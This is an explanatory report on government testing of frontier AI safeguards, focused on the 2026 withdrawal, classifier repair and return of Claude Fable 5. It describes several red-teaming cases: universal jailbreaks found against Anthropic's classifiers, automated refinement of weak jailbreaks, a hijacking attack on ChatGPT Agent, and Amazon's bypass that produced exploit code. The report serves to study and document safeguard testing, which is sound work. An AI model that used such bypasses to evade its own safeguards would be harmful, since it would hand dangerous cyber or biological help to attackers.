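# Government review of frontier AI safeguards before a model is released or restored

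## What a safeguard review is and who carries one out

In a safeguard review, a body outside the company that built an AI model tests how well the model's protections against misuse hold up under attack. These reviews cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Some of these models can find and exploit software flaws or give real help with dangerous biology, and their developers offer them to the public only with protections in place. A government worried about these abilities has reason to check the protections as well as the model.

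In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Department of Commerce, reviews safeguards under agreements that developers sign voluntarily. Its closest counterpart abroad is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The clearest case so far is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 after a government order and brought back on 1 July, once CAISI had tested the model's safety classifiers.

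### The basic terms

Suppose a model is very good at finding security holes in software and writing code to exploit them. A hospital's network engineers could use it to find and fix holes in their own systems, but a criminal could use it to break in. The developer wants to sell to the hospital without helping the criminal, so it adds safeguards, which are any measures that stop or limit misuse. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, monitors accounts and bans those that look malicious, and runs a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as potentially harmful. If the criminal asks for break-in code, the classifier blocks the request, although the model is still able to write the code.

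A classifier can fail in two ways. It can block a harmless request, such as a hospital engineer's question about a flaw. This is a false positive, and enough of them will drive customers away. It can also fail to stop a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks work for only one narrow task, but a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, so a criminal can reuse it for new requests and share it with others. Most of the work in a safeguard review is red-teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would to find such gaps before criminals do.

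Anthropic's products come close to this example. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the company released Fable 5 to everyone and gave a small number of trusted organisations Mythos 5, a version of the same model without the strict biological and cyber safeguards. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too great a cyber risk for public release. The Center for AI Safety inferred that if users can easily jailbreak Fable 5, the public has something close to the version that Anthropic held back. The case for releasing such a model to the public depends on its safeguards, so they need to be tested separately.

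### Capability evaluations, standards, certificates and licences

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers usually want safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal would hide the ability they are trying to measure. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, confirms that developers frequently supply models in this form. A version without trained refusals is called a helpful-only model. A safeguard review must instead assess the release configuration, which is the exact combination of model, classifiers and settings that users will get.

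Safeguard tests and capability tests share tools. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers a range of versions, from unprotected to fully protected, so that they could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. The helpful-only versions also let them score how harmful an answer was. But a result from one kind of test does not carry over to the other, because a model with weak safeguards may be harmless if it can do little, and a model with dangerous capabilities may be fit for release if its safeguards are good.

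OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows the division in practice. CAISI had spent more than a year evaluating what OpenAI's models could do in cyber, chemical and biological domains. In a separate project that began in May 2025, UK AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop biological misuse.

A standard is a written method or requirement meant for everyone, and CAISI helps write voluntary ones. In November 2026 it asked for public comment on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model. The comment period is open until February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Such a guide can make reviews more consistent, but it contains no finding about any particular model. Certification is a formal statement by a certifier that a named product meets a published standard, so that buyers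 can rely on the statement without repeating the test. CAISI's official list of tasks does not include issuing certificates.

A licence is a legal permission, and selling without one is an offence. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary window for the government to see certain models early. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the order expressly rules out being interpreted as a licensing or clearance requirement.

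In American car safety, one agency both runs tests and sets standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. The Associated Press drew this comparison in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI can run similar tests on AI models, but it has no power to prescribe standards. The difference between testing and regulating is harder to see when a model is already off the market and can't return until it has been tested, as happened with Fable 5. Even then, the review only provides evidence, and someone else decides whether to restore the model.

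### Why a developer's own tests may not be enough

Government reviewers can find vulnerabilities even in safeguards that developers have tested at length, although developers know their own systems better than any outsider. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of internal and external testing on its biological safeguards, across three campaigns. UK AISI's work on the same safeguards still produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described faults in the product's configuration that could let malicious material pass in or out without triggering moderation. Someone who tested only the classifier, however thoroughly, would probably have missed those faults.

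CAISI and UK AISI tested several early versions of Anthropic's classifiers, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release, and found universal jailbreaks that hid harmful exchanges from the classifiers. One exploited a weakness open to a whole class of attacks, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching that one jailbreak. The government testers also built an automated system that repeatedly improved a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one.

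CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, concerned attacks on the user by outsiders rather than misuse by the user. In July 2025 CAISI found two new vulnerabilities, which it at first thought useless to an attacker because other parts of the product's design blocked them. It then combined them with a hijacking attack on the AI agent itself. This worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems open to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The attack required expertise in both ordinary software security and the unusual ways AI agents fail, a combination few teams have.

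These accounts come from the developers, who published them on the same day in September 2025 and had good reason to present the partnerships favorably. Neither company reports how often its safeguards failed before and after the fixes. The testers also had help that no real attacker would have, including inside information about how the safeguards were designed. The developers' claim that outsiders found serious vulnerabilities they had not fixed is still credible, because a company gains little by inventing faults in its own product.

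Developers also have a commercial incentive to release a model. A developer loses sales with another month of testing, and it loses customers if a stricter classifier blocks harmless requests. When it finds a weakness in its own safeguards, it decides whether that weakness matters, and the incentive can bias the decision towards release even if everyone acts in good faith.

A competent private firm could correct for much of this. A government tester can mostly add knowledge of the threat. Anthropic singles out expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack, by what route and with what resources). If a jailbroken model gives a partial answer about a weapon, whether the answer matters depends on what real attackers already know and where they get stuck, some of which is secret. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments.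 NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part, with regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts.

This advantage is limited because CAISI's mandate is to lead *unclassified* evaluations. The executive order gave the classified benchmarking of models' cyber abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (letter from the Office of Senator Budd, June 2026). When a CAISI review draws on classified knowledge, much of it probably has to come from other agencies, so a reader of the result would want to know whether they took part.

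### CAISI: origin, mandate and powers

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It has always been part of NIST, a federal body that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

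The new mandate made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. It was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems and look for back doors in those of adversaries. The unit that tests American models also promotes American industry, since it was to help resist what the department regards as burdensome regulation of American technology abroad. None of its listed tasks mentions safeguards by name. The closest is developing guidelines to measure and improve the security of AI systems, and in practice CAISI's safeguard testing has depended on what developers agreed to.

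By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts call the change more aspirational than accurate. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre was still called CAISI when it tested Fable 5, so the older name is clearer for that review.

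The centre reports directly to the director of NIST, who has also been its acting head since July, when *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported the last director's resignation. It is not a regulator and cannot make a company hand over a model, delay a release or repair a fault. The government restricted Fable 5 through an export control directive, which is outside CAISI's mandate. CAISI depends on developers choosing to give it access, and its findings have an effect only if a developer or another part of government acts on them.

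### The agreements with developers

The first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced them as the first of their kind between the US government and industry. Each was a memorandum of understanding that set a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release.

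On 5 May 2026 NIST announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five. By then CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025. The agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and other research, and their stated purposes include sharing information and driving "voluntary product improvements". A safeguard review is meant to work in this voluntary way, with the government finding a weakness and the company choosing to fix it.

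The same announcement said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that remained unreleased. NIST gives no breakdown, but capability evaluations may well make up most of the total, since the announcement's next paragraphs are about national security capabilities and models with safeguards reduced or removed. The total is good evidence that CAISI has evaluated many frontier models, but it gives little indication of how often CAISI has tested a finished set of safeguards in the form that users would meet.

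### Staff and money

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams, describes them as small and gives no headcount. As of 30 September 2026, none was hiring. The Agent Security team handles jailbreaking and red-teaming, while separate Cyber and Chem/Bio teams run capability evaluations in their fields. A review of a cyber classifier would presumably need people from both the Agent Security and Cyber teams, some to get past the classifier and others to judge whether the model's output was dangerous.

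Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the total at about $15 million by adding a share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. One stated purpose of the loan was to test AI models and safeguards.

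Those sums allow a rough estimate of the missing headcount. IFP puts the full yearly cost of one technical employee at about $350,000, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people and $15 million for a little over 40, before any spending on computing or contractors. Staff on loan from other agencies could raise the number. This small group has to cover five developers that release models every few months, as well as evaluate foreign systems and write guidelines, so it will have to be selective about what it tests in each review.

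CAISI's funding may rise from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027 under a request presented in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). A House bill to write the centre into law would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that the real need was closer to $100 million. IFP estimates that $26 million would fund a minimal version of the centre and $84 million would fund one that could carry out all its tasks under the Action Plan. Recruitment is also difficult because the people who can do this testing could earn far more in private companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the same hearing that CAISI should recruit them for limited tours of duty, as FedScoop reported.

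### UK AISI

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does much the same work for the British government. The Associated Press, in ABC News, put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year. The two bodies have worked on the same systems, including Anthropic's classifiers. UK AISI's agreement with OpenAI is voluntary, as are CAISI's agreements.

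UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 is one of the most detailed public examples of a government testing safeguards. From May until the release of GPT-5 in August, UK AISI's testers looked for universal jailbreaks against the biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and the testers attacked again. The teams met about once a week. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the whole system became substantially stronger. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many automatic warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans so the testers could continue, but an ordinary attacker who set off that many warnings would probably have lost their account before finishing.

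## How Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn, tested and restored

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended it on 12 June after a government order, and restored it on 1 July. Much of the public record consists of Anthropic's posts, government letters that reporters have seen, and interviews with officials and company insiders who spoke anonymously. Anthropic and the government disagree about several events, including whether the government sought the company's cooperation before it acted.

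### Two versions of one model

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 together on 9 June. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that provides selected cyber defenders and infrastructure companies with Anthropic's strongest models for finding software flaws. It planned to give a few biologists another version, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber safeguards still on.

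Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered it instead and the user got a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The company calls this a safety margin, and according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch.

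Before the launch, a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, produced no universal jailbreak of these safeguards in more than 1,000 hours. Outside red-teaming groups had not found one either, but UK AISI, a government tester, had made progress towards one during a brief first round of testing. Anthropic knew this when it released the model. It argued that nobody can completely rule out universal jailbreaks, and said it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

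The US government had also looked at Fable 5, though it is unclear how closely. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the government among the testers who together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards in the weeks before launch. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested the model and approved its release. Another source, cited in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), made the weaker claim that officials had raised no objection in several conversations. Neither news article quotes an official confirming that the government cleared the release.

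Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test case for the new executive order on frontier models, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

### Amazon's finding

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 in the days after its release when they found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards. It identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026).

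Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about the finding on Thursday 11 June. Two people familiar with Amazon told Nolan that Jassy mentioned it during a call arranged for another purpose, and that officials then encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models. A person familiar with the discussions told Cai and Haslett instead that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. If that is right, officials were already looking for problems with the model two days after its release.

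Senior officials met on Friday morning. A White House official said they had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". They then called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three times. Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and less risky than a broad jailbreak. Officials urged him to take Fable 5 down voluntarily. He asked for more time and information and made no commitment, which Bessent called a "bad decision", according to a senior White House official. The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time.

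### What the order required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order in a letter to Amodei. The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined the case, but reporters obtained copies. Its central requirement was that, until further notice, Anthropic apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

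The licence requirement covered "deemed exports", in which a foreign national receives controlled technology while in the United States. Anthropic therefore needed a licence even to let its own foreign employees use the models. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply. The department had never used export controls in this way, and lawyers questioned whether it had the authority to do so.

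Reporters who saw the letter described its reasoning differently. Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, said Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, and Anthropic complained that it had received no specific details. These accounts could both be accurate if Lutnick named the foreign users the government feared but did not explain what about Fable 5 had created the danger. Neither outlet reported that the letter mentioned a jailbreak.

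The order also covered Mythos 5, although Amazon's finding concerned Fable 5. Anthropic had already lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5 for its vetted users, so a jailbreak would have given them little they didn't already have. Restricting both models is more consistent with concern about who could access them than with concern about one jailbreak.

Americans could still legally use both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both for everyone and kept its other models available. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reported that the NSA, which had been using the latest Mythos version, was among the users affected.

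### Conflicting accounts of the cause

An administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the export controls, and a source familiar with the calls said that the company had dismissed the government's first concerns. A senior White House official told Cai and Haslett, "Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours". The official added that colleagues who had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb were baffled that he would not take the model down.

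People close to Anthropic deny nearly all of this. They say the government set a 90-minute deadline for taking the models down, gave no details of the threat and never asked the company to work with it. They also say Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Officials claimed that Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat, which a company spokesperson called "absolutely false". According to a person close to the company, Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes of the first request, and Anthropic had offered other senior leaders before then.

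Despite their different language, both accounts report that the government asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down on 12 June, and neither reports that Anthropic agreed before the order arrived. The claim that the company refused to act therefore depends on whether "act" means withdrawing the model or repairing it. Nolan reports that officials demanded one or the other. Anthropic announced its repair 18 days later, so if the 90-minute deadline was real, withdrawal was probably the only way to meet it. The evidence supports the claim that Anthropic did not agree to withdraw the model, but does not establish that it refused to repair it.

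The two sides also differ on how much evidence the government had. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that it had found and reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. Three people familiar with the government's thinking told Cai and Haslett that other companies besides Amazon had raised concerns. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic disputes that any reported jailbreak did this, and the other five companies have not been named.

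When Anthropic first described the demonstration on 12 June, it said the demonstration had found "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" but did not mention any exploit code. Anthropic disclosed the single exploit on 30 June, along with its finding that weaker models could write the same code.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser and an opponent of regulation, publicly defended the order on 13 June. He wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem, after which the government could lift the controls and Fable 5 could return to general release, which is broadly what happened.

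A month later, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave a different explanation. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). According to Fox Business, people in three parts of the administration thought Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply. If they are right, the decision depended on the company's conduct as well as the model's risk, which is hard to reconcile with Kessler's account.

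### From the order to the return

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the signatories argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken useful tools from defenders. They also wanted an open and scientific process for judging such risks.

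Anthropic's technical staff were meanwhile talking to officials almost daily. On 15 June they met at the Commerce Department, with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross present. The controls remained in place after the talks, and officials still believed that users could disable some of the model's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the legal authority, technical evaluations and review process behind the decision, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026).

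Lutnick partly reversed the order on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". The company no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to "entities identified in Annex A to this letter", to those entities' foreign employees or to its own foreign staff. Lutnick called the recipients "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), and Nextgov put their number at around 100. He kept the right to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

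Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. The government could manage the risk by choosing which organisations received it. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its return depended much more on its built-in safeguards.

On 30 June Lutnick wrote on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" for both models. He added that the department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In a third letter to the company, which Frenkel and Swanson quoted in The New York Times, Lutnick credited Anthropic with taking steps "in close coordination with the US government" to address the risks of both models.

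Lutnick attached conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

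Lutnick has not said publicly which technical result changed the government's mind, and the parts of the letters that reporters have quoted do not identify it. Axios reported on 27 June that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns, and Fox Business said much the same when the controls ended. The most obvious candidate is Anthropic's new classifier, but the company's promises about future conduct may have mattered as much, since Lutnick named them as terms of the decision.

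### The new classifier

Anthropic says it worked closely with the government to train an improved safety classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier stops that technique more than 99% of the time, and that when it fails, the model's answer may be too sparse to help an attacker. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, but Anthropic's post gives only "over 99%". The figure covers one known technique, and Anthropic did not publish the test behind it.

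As at launch, users whose requests are blocked get a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It gave no new rate to compare with the earlier figure of fewer than 5% of sessions, so outsiders can't tell how much the change affects ordinary users.

The repair was awkward for Anthropic to defend because, by the company's own account, it made the product less useful to programmers in order to block something unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic maintained throughout that Amazon's technique had reached only into the safety margin and had produced routine defensive work. The government evidently took the finding more seriously, and its order gave Anthropic a strong reason to block the technique whichever side was right.

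The repair may also have blocked more than Amazon's technique. Anthropic's longer post described one improved classifier aimed at the reported behaviour, but its X post announced "a new set of classifiers to target and block more cybersecurity tasks", as Fox Business reported. The X post suggests broader blocking, which would help to explain the extra false positives, but neither post is detailed enough to establish whether the blocking was broader.

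Anthropic promised to keep refining the classifiers and opened a programme for outside researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's changes to Fable 5's biology safeguards substantially reduce false positives.

### What is public about CAISI's part

The only public evidence that CAISI tested these safeguards is one sentence in Anthropic's post of 30 June. According to the company, CAISI researchers tested both the earlier and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong." CAISI does not appear to have published a statement, report or figures of its own. According to the Center for AI Safety, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations days after the June executive order.

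Anthropic wrote that the researchers "agree" that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", which leaves open whether they chose those words or accepted the company's description. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, omitted this ambiguity and reported Anthropic as saying that CAISI had tested the new safeguards and described them in those words. The article's subheading also called the safeguards "US-Approved", although Anthropic had not claimed that CAISI approved the model.

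Anthropic's sentence also covers the earlier safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had bypassed. If CAISI thought those were extraordinarily strong too, its overall verdict can't by itself explain why the government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June and released it on 30 June. In that case, the government based its decision either on something narrower, such as the block on Amazon's technique, or partly on other grounds.

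The Commerce Department has said very little about CAISI's role. At the July hearing, a member of Congress pressed Kessler on whether the export control bureau had done its own analysis before the order. Kessler replied that this kind of assessment belongs elsewhere in the department and cited CAISI, according to S&P Global. This suggests that CAISI contributed to the original decision as well as to the later testing. But Kessler is not reported to have said that CAISI had examined Amazon's jailbreak by 12 June, and officials have described only the NSA as checking the finding that day.

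It is also unclear whether CAISI tested Fable 5 before its release. A test would have been normal, since CAISI had an early-access agreement with Anthropic and had attacked the classifiers on earlier Claude models before their launch. But the launch post named UK AISI and not CAISI, and the statement of 12 June referred only to "the US government". The later remark that CAISI had tested the "prior" safeguards gives no date for the test. CAISI could have tested them in May or early June, or after the withdrawal as a baseline for judging the new classifier.

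The date of CAISI's tests affects what the case shows about reviews before release. If CAISI tested the safeguards before 9 June, it either missed a technique that Amazon's researchers found within two days of the launch or saw something similar and did not think it serious. If it tested them only afterwards, the case provides no evidence of how well CAISI reviews models before release.

No public document shows how many people CAISI assigned to the work, how long they had or what access Anthropic gave them. Public documents also don't show whether they measured the 99% figure themselves, tested the exact configuration that returned on 1 July or looked at the biology safeguards. No one has published a recommendation from CAISI to lift the controls. Lutnick announced the decision to lift them and attributed it to an evaluation by the export control bureau. Kessler later said the bureau relies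 on others in the department for such assessments.

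## What authority the review rests on

A developer can lawfully decline a safeguard review by CAISI. No federal statute requires one, CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and Executive Order 14409 sets no penalty for not participating. Declining could still be risky, because the Commerce Department showed with Fable 5 that it can cut off a model's foreign users within hours.

Officials have since presented that power as a reason to cooperate. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the executive order. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, also said that export controls can rein in AI companies (Stan,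 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

A developer that cooperates can still face the controls. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Anthropic gave the government a preview of its model before launch and worked with officials to reduce the risks, but the government still issued the order. No developer is reported to have refused a review outright, so the consequences of refusing have to be inferred from the government's powers and from two releases in the summer of 2026.

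### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Its third section gave officials 60 days to do two things.

They first had to build a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tests of what a model can do in advanced cyber operations, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others.

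The officials' other task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The access is subject to protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and to limits on use and disclosure. The order leaves the actual terms to be negotiated.

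Earlier drafts reportedly had a 90-day access period, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The final order sets 30 days, counted back from the model's release to "other trusted partners", not from its public release as many accounts say. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long the partners may have a model before the public gets it. A developer could therefore follow the order exactly and still face an open-ended wait before public release.

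The last clause of section 3 rules out using the section to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives developers only limited protection, because the clause doesn't limit officials' powers under other laws. Section 5 expressly preserves those powers and prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. When the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days after the order, it used export control law, and the company could not have sued to enforce the clause.

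Even without that clause, the order could not have created a licensing system, according to Just Security. Trump invoked no specific statute, and courts would quickly block a mandatory scheme for a large industry if it had no plausible statutory basis. If that is right, the scheme is voluntary because the president had no power to make it mandatory.

Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work. The Commerce Department takes part through the director of NIST, one of several officials the lead agencies must consult. CAISI is not named. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still expected CAISI to have a meaningful part in reviews, because much of the government's expertise is there. CAISI went on to test Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer.

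The choice of the NSA has drawn criticism. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets secret criteria, which also do not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. It proposed bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors.

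The more basic limit for a safeguard review is that the order concerns what a model can do. The order's benchmark measures cyber capability, and section 3 does not call for testing whether a classifier holds up under attack. The benchmark does not cover biological misuse, which Fable 5's classifiers also screened for. Reviewers could use the 30 days of access to attack safeguards, but CAISI's agreement with each developer is still the firmer basis for such testing.

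### The framework finished in August

Officials completed the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that they previewed it on 4 August to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House has kept the text private, so outsiders know its contents only from people who were briefed. Their accounts may be imprecise, because officials did not let them scan or photograph the document and they have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

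Axios reported in early August, citing several people briefed on the meetings, that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source told Axios in September that the government was in effect saying to companies, "you know what I mean". Trump's order had called for a more exact standard, based on a threshold on a cyber benchmark. The classified process may well include such a threshold, but a company that can't see it has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

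Open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, are exempt, and the framework says that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Officials told the August meeting that they were considering an extension to open models, according to Mitchell. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying of two Chinese open models that "this was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". An extension would be hard to make work because a voluntary scheme covers only developers who agree to take part. Someone who runs an open model on their own computers can also leave out the developer's classifiers, so reviewing those classifiers would reveal little about the risk.

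During the 30 days, the models would be stored in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from various parts of the administration would review them, with no single office in charge. The officials encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible, which helps safeguard testing because an early version may not have its final classifiers.

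A month later, in September, Axios' sources still did not know how a developer should approach the government, who would review its model or how to tell whether a model was covered. The framework also had no process for publicly reporting harm that a model causes before its release. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

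### The "is informed" letter

The government's real power to compel comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under this law, the Commerce Department controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations.

BIS can change those rules by publishing a proposal and inviting comment, but an "is informed" letter is much faster. In the letter, BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions, and the requirement applies immediately. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step towards public rules. The chip designer Nvidia received some in 2025, according to HSF Kramer.

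BIS can send an "is informed" letter without involving other agencies or the public. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that they don't have to sign off on these letters and that the Fable 5 order had no interagency review. BIS also doesn't have to obtain a technical finding from CAISI before it sends a letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies when it should use open rules that apply to everyone.

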